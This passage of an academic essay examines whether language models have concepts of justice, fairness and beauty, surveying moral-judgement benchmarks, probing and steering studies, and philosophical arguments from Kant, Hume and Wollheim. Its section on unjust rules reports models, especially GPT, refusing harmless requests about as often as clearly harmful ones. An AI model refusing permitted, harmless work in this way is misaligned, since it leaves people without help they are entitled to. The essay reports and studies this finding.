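A language model learns from many such communities at once. If the property that regulates the use of "right" fixed its meaning, the model's word would be tied to a mixture of properties and might refer to nothing in particular. On Horgan and Timmons's view, this mixture is not a problem. A model could learn one concept along with several conceptions of it, because its training text includes arguments between the people who hold them. Those arguments are evidence that people with different standards are discussing the same subject, unlike the writers of the valley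 and plateau diaries, whose identical sentences had different meanings.

But a model could also learn the standards without learning what connects them. It might apply one standard to a question written in the style of an economist and another to the same question written in the style of a priest, without detecting that the answers conflict. And if a moral word's meaning depends on its role in making decisions, a model that only described other people's decisions would have learned only part of that meaning.

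### Whether models grasp morality "in concept"

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that base models already have moral concepts and that post-training narrows their grasp of them. It starts from a theory of meaning in which a thing's content consists entirely of its relations to other things. In this theory, the concept of fairness is everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, such as impartiality, reward for effort and a child's "That's unfair!".

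This is close to the inferentialist view that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning, but it includes more in the concept. Rawls's concept of justice is a thin core that rival conceptions share, whereas this one includes all of those conceptions. It would also include the landowner's belief that slaves are due nothing, without indicating whether that belief is central to fairness or a perversion of it. Someone who has the concept needs some idea of which connections matter.

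The next premise is that values are social objects, which people make and remake through what they say and do, so no value has a single fixed content. Pock and colleagues suggest that if a model calls "helping a friend spread fake news" acceptable, we should consider whether the answer reveals a moral outlook that some people hold before we correct it as a mistake. If values are made in this way, it is hard to see how a whole society could be wrong about justice. Yet they also describe society's existing web of meanings as "unfair and unjust", which seems to require a standard that the web as a whole fails to meet. They could reply that critics within the society supply that standard, but they would then have to explain why the critics are right.

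Third, they hold that all text taken together represents this web very well, because people share values mainly through language. A language model needs no body to learn these values, and a particular body might even be a distraction. They admit an important exception. Cultures that pass on their traditions by speech leave little text for a model to learn from, and so do people who were kept from writing, who often had the most to say about injustice.

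Finally, a model trained on this text reproduces its relations, including its contradictions. Training on people's ratings then "chisels away existing moral systems" and leaves the values of whoever did the training. Some evidence suggests that base models contain a jumble of outlooks. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes an experiment in which models chose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers built "ladders" of seven outcomes, each clearly better than the last, and checked whether a model chose outcomes more often the higher they were on the ladder. The base version of the model GLM 4.5 scored 10 percent for coherence, while the best post-trained models scored between 70 and 80 percent.

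Pock and colleagues could welcome the low score, since they think society contradicts itself too. But a society can contain contradictory views because different people hold them, and most of those people try to be consistent. A base model that approves of something in one sentence and condemns it in the next has not taken a side. Their argument is therefore a good reason to think that base models contain the materials for many conceptions of justice, but a weaker reason to think that anything in the model uses those conceptions as answers to the same question.

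### Right answers and good reasons

Older tests marked models' verdicts against an answer key. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a large set of moral questions with a section on justice. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the dataset's 1,008 hard cases about what people are entitled to expect. Many come in sets that differ by one detail. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A model therefore can't pass by reacting only to the word "dinner". But the questions and answers have been public for years, so a current model may have been trained on them.

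In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate, and calls for evaluating competence as well as performance. A model that says the sheriff mustn't frame the man performs well, but it is competent only if it says so because the man is innocent and would answer differently if he were guilty.

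Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that "you can perform well but not understand". The roadmap recommends testing models on cases they have not seen before, repeated in different words and formats, with some details that matter and some that do not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May does not think current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

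*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that tested models' ethics between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with reference answers. Only 27 judged the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reference answers are unsuitable where reasonable people disagree. They would ask instead whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, are supported by adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are understandable. This approach suits the division of the £120, where three answers are defensible. It also allows for extreme cases that have a right answer, as the Dreyfus case does.

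They also complain that most test cases have the irrelevant details already removed, which in their view does "99% of the work" for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from a research group in Australia, reports that GPT-4o beat ordinary people on four of five measures of moral reasoning on standard cases. When the team buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, several models did worse than people.

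The set of cases was small, and later results were better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again after the researchers added distractions. The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed much the same. According to Lazar, the distractions completely disrupted the answers of one much smaller model, so the test can detect failure.

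Lazar, who worked on several of these studies, thinks models have roughly solved the analysis of single written cases. Lazar's evidence includes a collection of 1,000 cases for which philosophers had written marking criteria. The best models' analyses scored only 60 to 70 percent by those criteria, but nobody knew how a philosopher would have scored. When Lazar's team had models write the criteria instead, the models' criteria matched the philosophers' by as much as 89 percent. Knowing which considerations bear on a case is a large part of having a concept of justice, but someone could list them all correctly and still weigh them differently every time.

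### Details that should not matter

Models have done worst at weighing. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models, all now old, judge who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then changed how each story was told while keeping the quarrel the same.

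| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different day or an extra sentence | 7.5% |
| Telling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |

Small edits changed the models' answers no more often than asking the same question again, which changed them in 4 to 13 percent of cases. The models therefore passed the test suggested by the roadmap's Monday and Tuesday example. A change in point of view is less clearly irrelevant. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, so a careful listener might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a neutral narrator's. There is no similar justification for the models' answers changing when the instructions were moved.

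Most of the verdict changes came in unclear cases. When a model had first said that nobody was at fault, changes to the story altered its verdict 54 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent when it had blamed the other person. In one story, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine questions her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. If the models had only been flattering him, their verdicts should have moved the other way. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the stories without asking for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed the storyteller fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. The models mostly gave sympathy and practical advice instead.

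Newer models can be even less stable when they have to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three imaginary jobs. In one, the model had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts and figures, set the stakes at five levels, and ran each combination 100 times.

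For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they made a given choice by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always made a particular choice under one wording and almost never made it under another. A judge whose verdicts depended on the clerk's phrasing would badly violate the rule that like cases be treated alike.

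Yet the same models responded sensibly to relevant details. As the extra cost to the customer rose from a trivial sum to half a month's pension, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan fell from 96 percent to 2 percent. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, verdicts either held steady or moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models have a stable policy that wording disturbs or no policy at all. The orderly response to stakes fits the first explanation better, since a system that reacted only to wording would not be expected to treat a larger bill as worse. But these results are averages across five wordings, so they don't describe the single decision a customer gets.

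Irrelevant details sway people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. The researchers put short passages about pleasant or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a bad smell, before moral questions. The unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the clearly better action. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models were very small, and the studies of people measured different things, so the effect sizes can't be compared. The human experiments do show that someone can have moral concepts and still be swayed by something irrelevant. A person who learned that a lawnmower had affected their verdict would normally want to reconsider it, but Shaw and colleagues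 did not test whether a model would.

### Unjust rules

Another of Lazar's studies tested models on cases where law and justice conflict. The team collected requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody, along with requests that a model clearly ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, but every model refused some requests to get round rules that did not deserve to be upheld.

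At face value, the GPT results suggest that the model confuses what is just with what the rules say, but Lazar attributes them to post-training that teaches models to respect authority of any kind. A model that refuses to help might still recognise the rule as unjust if asked, as people who administer bad rules often do. The study is therefore a better test of whether judgments about justice guide a model's help than of whether the model can make those judgments.

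### Other languages and cultures

If models learn from many communities, the language of a question might decide which community's conception they apply. The studies that MINT reviews, mostly from 2023 and 2024, have conflicting results. GPT-4 reasoned about as well as graduate students on a standard psychological test in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but two weaker models did no better than chance in Hindi. A study of trolley problems in 107 languages found no strong evidence that models did worse in some languages than others. Another study found that both the model and the language affected how much weight answers gave to care, loyalty and other moral concerns. Models trained mainly on English text stressed personal autonomy, while those trained mainly on Chinese text stressed family and social harmony.

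Failing in Hindi is clearly a flaw in the model, but differences between languages in how it weighs autonomy against family loyalty are harder to interpret, because people who speak those languages may differ in the same way. Researchers could follow up with a test based on the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. They could ask a model about a disputed inheritance in English, ask again in Chinese, and then show it both verdicts. If it treated the verdicts as conflicting and gave reasons for preferring one, that would be evidence that it has a single concept of justice. If it endorsed each verdict in its own language and saw no conflict, that would suggest it has a separate concept in each language.

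Post-training may also make models too uniform to reflect real disagreement. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, models called tragic choices difficult, but nearly all resolved them the same way. In earlier research, people who found such choices difficult had picked roughly at random. Uniform answers would be desirable if one option were clearly more just, but in a contested case they suggest that the models have settled on one conception of justice even while calling the choice difficult.

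### Dividing the treasure

Some of the most precise tests ask models to judge a division of goods, because economists have defined several kinds of fairness exactly. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered. In each, four pirates divide ten items, and the model plays one of them. Write v(S) for the value that this pirate puts on a set of items S. A division is proportional for a pirate with share A if

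v(A) ≥ v(all the items) / 4,

and it is envy-free for that pirate if v(A) ≥ v(B) for every other pirate's share B.

In one example, the treasure is worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73. A quarter of $236 is $59, so your share is proportional. But suppose another pirate gets the diamond, the radio and the basketball, which are worth $100 to you. You would then prefer that pirate's share, so the division isn't envy-free. Envy-freeness is the stricter standard. The four shares add up to $236, so at least one must be worth $59 or more to you. If you prefer no other share to yours, then yours must be worth at least $59 too.

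People and models ranked these standards in the same order: envy-free divisions first, then proportional ones, then several weaker kinds. But people accepted the weaker kinds about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. A model and the person who got the same question gave the same answer between 55 and 67 percent of the time, and the newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did no better than the small ones. Models and people agreed most when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

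The standard that models applied also depended on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the three models whose written reasoning they examined mostly compared it with a quarter of the total or with the other shares. When asked whether to keep the share or swap it, the same models reasoned mainly about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the division was fair, which is questionable because someone can think a division fair and still want the diamond. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, while a substantial number of people did, but that is a difference in generosity more than in the concept of fairness.

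*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study, had the models themselves divide the goods. It found that people cared more than models about equitability, which means that everyone values their own share equally. The models chose an equitable division only when it was also envy-free. Neither preference is a mistake. People and models may have been applying rival conceptions of fairness, with people seeking equal satisfaction and models seeking freedom from envy.

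All these standards treat the people involved as interchangeable. None of the pirates dug up the chest alone, was injured doing it or has children to feed. Conceptions of justice differ mostly over how much such facts should matter.

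## Fairness and other moral notions in the internal states of models

A model's verdicts on different cases can't show whether a single notion of fairness produced them all. Researchers who look for such a notion in a model's internal states mostly take their categories from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to describe people's moral concerns. The theory distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. A rival school holds that all of these concerns are based on the perception that someone is being harmed.

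In moral foundations theory, "fairness" is only part of justice. Its typical violations are cheating, fraud and exploitation. The conviction of Dreyfus was unjust, but it also harmed an innocent man and involved an abuse of authority, so it would fall under several of the theory's foundations. Recent versions also split fairness into equality, which is roughly the egalitarian's view, and proportionality, which is roughly the view of someone who would pay fruit pickers by the basket.

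Moral foundations theory puts care and fairness together because both protect individuals, and puts loyalty, authority and sanctity together because they hold groups together. If models had picked up this structure from text, their internal states for fairness should resemble those for care more than those for authority. Two studies from 2026 tested for this resemblance, and neither found it.

### Cheating and bad manners

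Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base and a post-trained version. They started with a standard set of one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, sorted by moral foundation, and used another model to expand it to about 200 per category. People rated the new descriptions about as wrong as the old ones. For comparison, the team used breaches of convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. To get the fairness direction at each layer, they subtracted the average internal state for these breaches from the average for unfair acts.

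They then scored Reddit posts along each direction. People had labelled these posts by moral concern, and the posts had not been used to build the directions. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations tended to score higher on the matching direction than non-moral posts did. Base models aren't trained on human ratings of their answers, so such training can't explain this result.

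The differences were small, though. For the typical base model, the AUROC was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to detect, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest, with fairness in between. These figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best, and the team excluded layers where posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this reversal occurred at a third of the layers, averaged over the five foundations. Fairness was a particular problem in the Llama family, where three of the four versions had the reversal at some layers.

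Reddit posts are a harder test than those used for most truth probes, because they differ greatly from the tidy sentences used to find the directions. Even a weak result on these posts is better evidence than a perfect result on more sentences like those, but it is well below the AUROCs above 0.95 that Ying and colleagues reported for truth.

Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the scores were for posts about each pair of moral foundations. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. It was closer to care, as predicted, only in the two versions of Qwen2.5 32B. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12.

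Yu and colleagues suspect that training draws fairness, loyalty and authority together by rewarding compliance. A simpler explanation may be that cheating usually breaks a rule made by someone in charge, so texts about unfairness and disobedience share much of their vocabulary. Either way, the fairness direction may partly track rule-breaking, which would make it a poor guide to whether a law is just. The mismatch with the theory is less worrying in itself, since people's questionnaire answers don't show the same two groups in every culture.

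### Six probes and not many sentences

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three base models from the OLMo family, with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters. For each of six moral foundations, including liberty, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, every probe correctly classified all 16 held-out sentences at its best layer. With so few test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent.

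The study mainly examines the angles between the six directions. If the model represented only that a text was moral, the directions would nearly coincide, with a cosine similarity close to 1. If the foundations had nothing in common, the similarity would be close to 0. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are distinct but share something.

Six non-moral probes, built in the same way to detect sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from this comparison that the shared part is specific to morality. But care and fairness are both moral concerns, while tense and topic have no obvious connection. Probes for six related non-moral subjects, such as six sports, would have made a stricter comparison, because they might share as much as the six foundations do.

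The study found no sign of the predicted groups, but its test could not have confirmed them. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted split would rank first by chance one time in ten if the directions had no real grouping. Researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty, so even ranking first would not have been enough. In the smallest model, the predicted split never ranked above fourth.

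The small number of training sentences also limits what the angles can show. A state in the smallest model has 2,048 numbers, and training sets a weight for each of them, plus a constant, from 64 examples. A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however we label them, unless they lie in a row. Similarly, a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can nearly always separate 64 examples, even if the labels are random. Many different directions would separate the examples equally well, and the one that training finds depends on the sentences.

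Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the probe directions were just noise by redrawing the training pairs 200 times, with repeats allowed, and retraining the probes each time. From the seventh layer on, the new directions had an average similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. This rules out pure noise, but the test is lenient because each redrawn set contains, on average, about 20 of the 32 original pairs.

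A check with entirely different sentences gave a weaker result. In the largest dense model, a fairness direction built from five of the original published descriptions had a similarity of only 0.14 with the one built from the study's own sentences. Two unrelated directions in a space that large would rarely exceed 0.05, so these two have something in common. Five descriptions is a very small sample, and angles can understate how alike two directions are in practice. Still, the direction changed so much with the sentences that it is hard to speak of a single fairness direction.

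At the eighth layer of the smallest OLMo model, the fairness direction was slightly more similar to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26), the same order that Yu and colleagues found. This agreement is weak evidence, because the directions shift by much more than that difference when the sentences change. Loyalty was also near authority in both studies. The results differ for sanctity, which stood alone in most of Yu and colleagues' models but paired most often with care in the OLMo models.

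Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, with 20 scenarios each. Each kind set two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The probes averaged 94.2 percent, but only at distinguishing dilemmas from neutral sentences, and each score is the best of 16 layers on about four test items. About 12 percent of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4 percent for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The model's representation of a dilemma between fairness and loyalty, for example, is therefore somewhat related to its representations of fairness and loyalty.

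Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88 percent as a sign that the model represents moral tension itself. The paper also gives a simpler explanation for at least part of it: the dilemmas read like stories, while the other sentences read like statements. Noise from training on only 16 pairs could account for more of it.

### The topic of fairness or a verdict

Neither study separates fair acts from unfair ones. Yu and colleagues' fairness direction runs from bad manners to cheating, both of which are misbehaviour, and Reblitz-Richardson's runs from neutral sentences to moral ones. Both directions could therefore reflect only a topic, like the probe that distinguished trials from meals but not fair trials from rigged ones.

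Yu and colleagues' finer-grained analysis supports the suspicion that they found topics. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Researchers used the same method to find Claude's Golden Gate Bridge direction. The team picked the features closest to each moral direction, had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated them most strongly, and had people check the descriptions.

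Only four of the nearly 70 features listed for four models were labelled "fairness". They responded to laws and court decisions, the quality of medical studies, the duties of businesses, and the idea that selfish people get what they deserve. The feature for medical studies seems to have little to do with fairness, and none of the four appears to represent a judgement that somebody has been treated unfairly. One passage about distributive justice activated a feature that the team classed under authority. The search covered only some layers and 50,000 web documents, so a feature that matches fairness more closely may exist.

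Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) appear to have come closest to separating just from unjust in the internal states of models. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, they trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS dataset in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. According to *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, the justice part consists of first-person claims about desert and impartiality, which annotators marked as reasonable or unreasonable. Both kinds of claim are about what somebody is owed, so the labels record a verdict on each claim rather than its topic.

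In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes were 84 to 95 percent accurate, depending on the part of the dataset. A probe trained on commonsense morality, which covers whether everyday acts are wrong, was right about justice claims only 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. At first sight, this is strong evidence that models represent justice separately from general approval.

Xu and colleagues then reworded the test items without changing their meaning, and the probes' outputs for the reworded items matched those for the originals poorly. The probes had partly learned the phrasing of each part of the dataset. Their failure to carry over from commonsense to justice may therefore reflect a difference in question style rather than a difference between two moral notions. This failure also contrasts with Ying and colleagues' study, in which truth probes carried over to ethical verdicts, although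 those probes classified whether a verdict was correct.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, also looked for a representation of a moral judgment, but of moral goodness in general rather than fairness. They subtracted the average internal state for 48 wicked acts from the average for 48 admirable ones. Scores along the resulting direction correlated with people's moral ratings of 464 other scenarios, but not significantly with properties such as the size of animals. This is much stronger evidence for a representation of moral goodness than the other studies provide for fairness. But an act can be wicked without being unfair, and the two sets of sentences differed in subject matter as well as moral merit.

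Moral goodness also affected judgements that had nothing to do with morality. Asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". Several models also rated an object as worth less money when it appeared beside a cruel act. The larger commercial models rated grammar correctly, but some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, still undervalued the objects. The models that made these mistakes behave somewhat like toy model P, whose verdict direction responded to a spoiled meal as it did to a rigged trial. Researchers would need to show that a probe for injustice isn't just detecting this kind of general badness.

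No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested models' internal states with just and unjust versions of the same event, varied the wording, and compared the results with those for other kinds of good and bad. The ETHICS dataset would be a reasonable place to start, since some of its items differ by a single detail.

### Emotional charge

People tend to write about wrongdoing with feeling, so the component the six moral directions share might be emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the main objection the study leaves unanswered. One of the six non-moral probes detected sentiment, but a single probe can't show how much several emotional subjects would have in common.

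The possibility is plausible because emotional tone has its own direction. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) kept the topic of a text fixed while switching between good and bad news, and the measured effects in the models also switched sign. Steering along the good-news direction then made responses to neutral prompts more positive. Bad news mattered most in early layers and good news in later ones. A similar test for fairness would keep the details of a trial fixed, change the verdict and measure what changes in the model.

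Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their descriptions with a program that scores sentiment by fixed rules. On a scale from −1 to 1, unfair acts averaged 0.04 and breaches of convention 0.01, so negative wording can't explain the difference. But such a program can miss the emotional effect of a sentence like "The landlord kept the widow's deposit," which is upsetting even though it contains no angry words. Cho and colleagues report that emotional tone does not explain why models confuse moral with economic value, but that is a related but different question.

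To separate fairness from feeling, researchers could compare events that are upsetting but not unfair, such as an avalanche burying a cabin, with events that are unfair but dull, such as a payroll clerk rounding every cleaner's wages down by a penny. The clerk should score higher than the avalanche on a direction for unfairness and lower on a direction for emotional charge. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* adds a feeling to the front of a claim about what someone deserves ("Feeling furious, I deserve..."). Researchers could use the same method to test whether the probe's score changes while the merits of the claim stay the same.

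### Steering towards fairness

Yu and colleagues steered models while the models answered a questionnaire about how strongly they endorsed each moral foundation. A model's score on an item is its expected rating, Σ t·p(t), where p(t) is the probability it gives to rating t on a five-point scale. The steering strength, ρ, is the size of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of a state at that layer, and ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed almost linearly with ρ.

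The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an overall slope of 1.42, so the strongest steering moved its ratings by about 0.28 of a point (1.42 × 0.2). In this model, steering affected fairness nearly as strongly as care and barely affected authority. Steering with the ten closest features usually had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction.

So the directions influence what models say about morality. But the main results cover only the foundation being steered, so they don't show that steering towards fairness left care unchanged. The team also chose, for each foundation, the layer where steering had the most effect. Endorsing fairness is also different from judging fairly, since someone can strongly agree that fairness matters and still side with a dishonest referee.

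Steering at these strengths did little damage to general knowledge. Across the 11 models tested with whole directions, scores on a standard multiple-choice exam fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. However, one of those models scored only 26 percent before steering, and guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the exam could hardly have revealed any harm to it. Steering with the ten features lowered the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 3.5 points. Yu and colleagues did not measure effects on bias, toxicity or how readily the models refuse requests.

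Reblitz-Richardson's steering results are more tentative. Adding the direction for a moral foundation shifted the model's writing towards that foundation, and removing the direction disrupted writing on that foundation more than on others. However, the experiments included no random directions for comparison, and the largest effects came from steering strong enough to push the model's internal states far outside their normal range.

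When researchers steered along verdict directions, the results diverged. For Xu and colleagues, steering changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate, which is further reason to think that their probes had picked up the format of the questions. Cho and colleagues had more success by reversing the moral direction. With v scaled to length 1, they replaced each state h with

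h − 2(h·v)v,

which turns the part of the state along v around and leaves everything else as it was. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, presumably because moral goodness no longer interfered with them. Simply removing the part along v did not work reliably, and the team doesn't know why. The remaining correlation of 0.68 suggests that the model has other routes to a moral rating.

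*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to studying how models act. Its steering vector comes from the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The vector is the difference between generous and selfish play across 655 features, and it can push a model toward either. But generosity isn't the same as fairness, since a player who gives away nine tenths of the money is more generous than one who splits it evenly, and arguably less fair.

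None of these experiments steers a model's internal state towards injustice while the model reads about a trial, so none tests whether a representation of injustice affects how it judges a case.

The questionnaire's fairness score also averages the items on equality and on proportionality, although the difference between them matters for justice. A model that came to favour equal shares more and rewarding effort less could end up with the same score. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) distinguishes two conceptions of fairness. One is formal equality, which treats everyone identically, and the other takes differences between groups into account where they matter, as when an examiner gives a blind candidate extra time. The study identified a separate population of neurons for each. The population for formal equality was about 11 percent smaller, and its neurons were more likely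 to be active together.

This is some evidence that models, like people who argue about the £120, hold rival conceptions of fairness in distinguishable forms. It doesn't show that a model treats them as rival answers to one question. If it does, strengthening one population should weaken the other's influence on the verdict when the two conflict. Even then, the verdict should still be against paying a picker more for being a friend's daughter.

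## What beauty is and whether judging it requires experience

Someone who reads a full account of the Dreyfus trial can judge that it was unjust without having been in the courtroom. But many philosophers think that nobody can judge a painting beautiful from a description alone, however full. If they are right, reading could teach a language model to judge injustice but not beauty.

"Beautiful" sometimes means only that something succeeds as art. In *Which Beauty? What Taste?*, Panos Paris uses an example from Roger Scruton to distinguish this broad sense from a narrower one. Bartók's music for *The Miraculous Mandarin* is a triumph but harsh, even ugly, so it is beautiful only in the broad sense. Fauré's *Pavane* is also beautiful in the narrower sense, which is the usual one outside philosophy. Paris connects this narrower sense with form and the pleasure people take in it.

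### Liking, popularity, skill and typicality

People usually like what they find beautiful, but someone can dislike a thing and still admit that it is beautiful. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant imagines someone who is asked whether a palace is beautiful and replies that vain rulers waste the people's sweat on such things. Kant is willing to agree, but points out that this doesn't answer the question. Someone who hates the palace for the labor wasted on it may still enjoy looking at it.

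A reader who gets no pleasure at all from a work is a harder case. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume describes a critic who fails to respond to a quality in a piece of writing. Another critic shows him that he admires the same quality elsewhere. Hume thinks the first critic must conclude that the fault lies in himself. Similarly, a reader bored by *Paradise Lost* could accept that it is beautiful.

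Popularity is also a poor guide to beauty. Emily Dickinson published only about ten of her nearly 1,800 poems, and hardly anyone had read the rest when she died, though they were presumably just as beautiful then. Lasting popularity is better evidence, because fashion and envy fade. Hume points out that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still pleasing readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

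A work can also be skillful without being beautiful. A portrait might have perfect anatomy, perspective and lighting, yet nobody would want to look at it twice. Kant similarly says that a poem may be "very neat and elegant, but without spirit".

A text predictor is especially likely to learn typicality instead of beauty, because its training rewards likely continuations. The two are related. Kant suggests that averaging the measurements of a thousand men would give the build of a beautiful man, at least by the standards of their country. But he calls such a figure "merely academically correct" and says it pleases only because nothing about it is wrong. He adds that a perfectly regular face usually "conveys nothing".

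### A pleasure that others ought to share

For Kant, someone who makes a judgement of taste, such as "this rose is beautiful", bases it on a feeling of pleasure but claims everyone's agreement. These two features are hard to reconcile. Someone who says Canary wine is pleasant will happily accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. But Kant thinks it would be laughable to defend a poem by saying it is "beautiful for me". A person who calls the poem beautiful thinks others ought to agree, even if he doesn't expect them to.

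The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* reduces the second feature to the idea that some judgements of beauty are better than others, and that most people can be wrong. The concept of beauty therefore allows for error, as the concepts of truth and justice do, but it differs from them in the role of pleasure.

Kant also denies that anyone can prove that something is beautiful. If a man dislikes a poem, neither a hundred admirers nor the rules of famous critics can make him find it beautiful. Kant compares him to a diner who hears that every ingredient of a dish is delicious but still has to taste it.

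In the twentieth century, Frank Sibley made a similar point about descriptions. A poem's beauty depends on ordinary features such as its words and their sounds, but no list of such features guarantees that it is beautiful. Keats is said to have first written "A thing of beauty is a constant joy" and then changed it to "A thing of beauty is a joy for ever". The lines are nearly the same in wording and meaning, and it would be hard to state a general rule explaining why the second is so much better.

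If Sibley is right, a model could not work out that a poem is beautiful by checking it against a list of features. But a neural network might instead detect a pattern in beautiful poems that nobody can put into words, much as people recognise their friends' faces without being able to state a rule. Sibley also made the separate claim that aesthetic judgement requires perception.

Kant would exclude models from judging beauty for another reason. He held that animals can find things pleasant and every rational being can recognise what is good, but only beings that are both animal and rational can find things beautiful. A pure spirit would find nothing beautiful, however well it reasoned, and presumably neither would a model.

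### The argument from experience

In 1980, Richard Wollheim formulated what he called the acquaintance principle. He wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on to one another only "within very narrow limits". He explicitly contrasted them with moral judgements. A sceptic about models can use the principle as follows:

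1. A judgement of beauty must rest on the judge's own experience of the object.
2. Language models have no such experience.
3. So language models do not judge beauty.
4. Anything that cannot judge beauty lacks the concept of beauty.
5. So language models lack the concept of beauty.

Testimony poses a problem for Premise 1. Suppose a friend with good taste tells you that a church in Lisbon is beautiful, and you believe her and plan a detour to see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), optimists think such a belief can be legitimate, while pessimists think it can't. But some pessimists accept that your friend's word could give you knowledge, and object only to your relying on it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen compares relying on testimony to a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. But the runner still reaches the finish line, and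 you still believe that the church is beautiful. You may have broken a rule about how to form such beliefs, but you still used the concept of beauty in forming this one.

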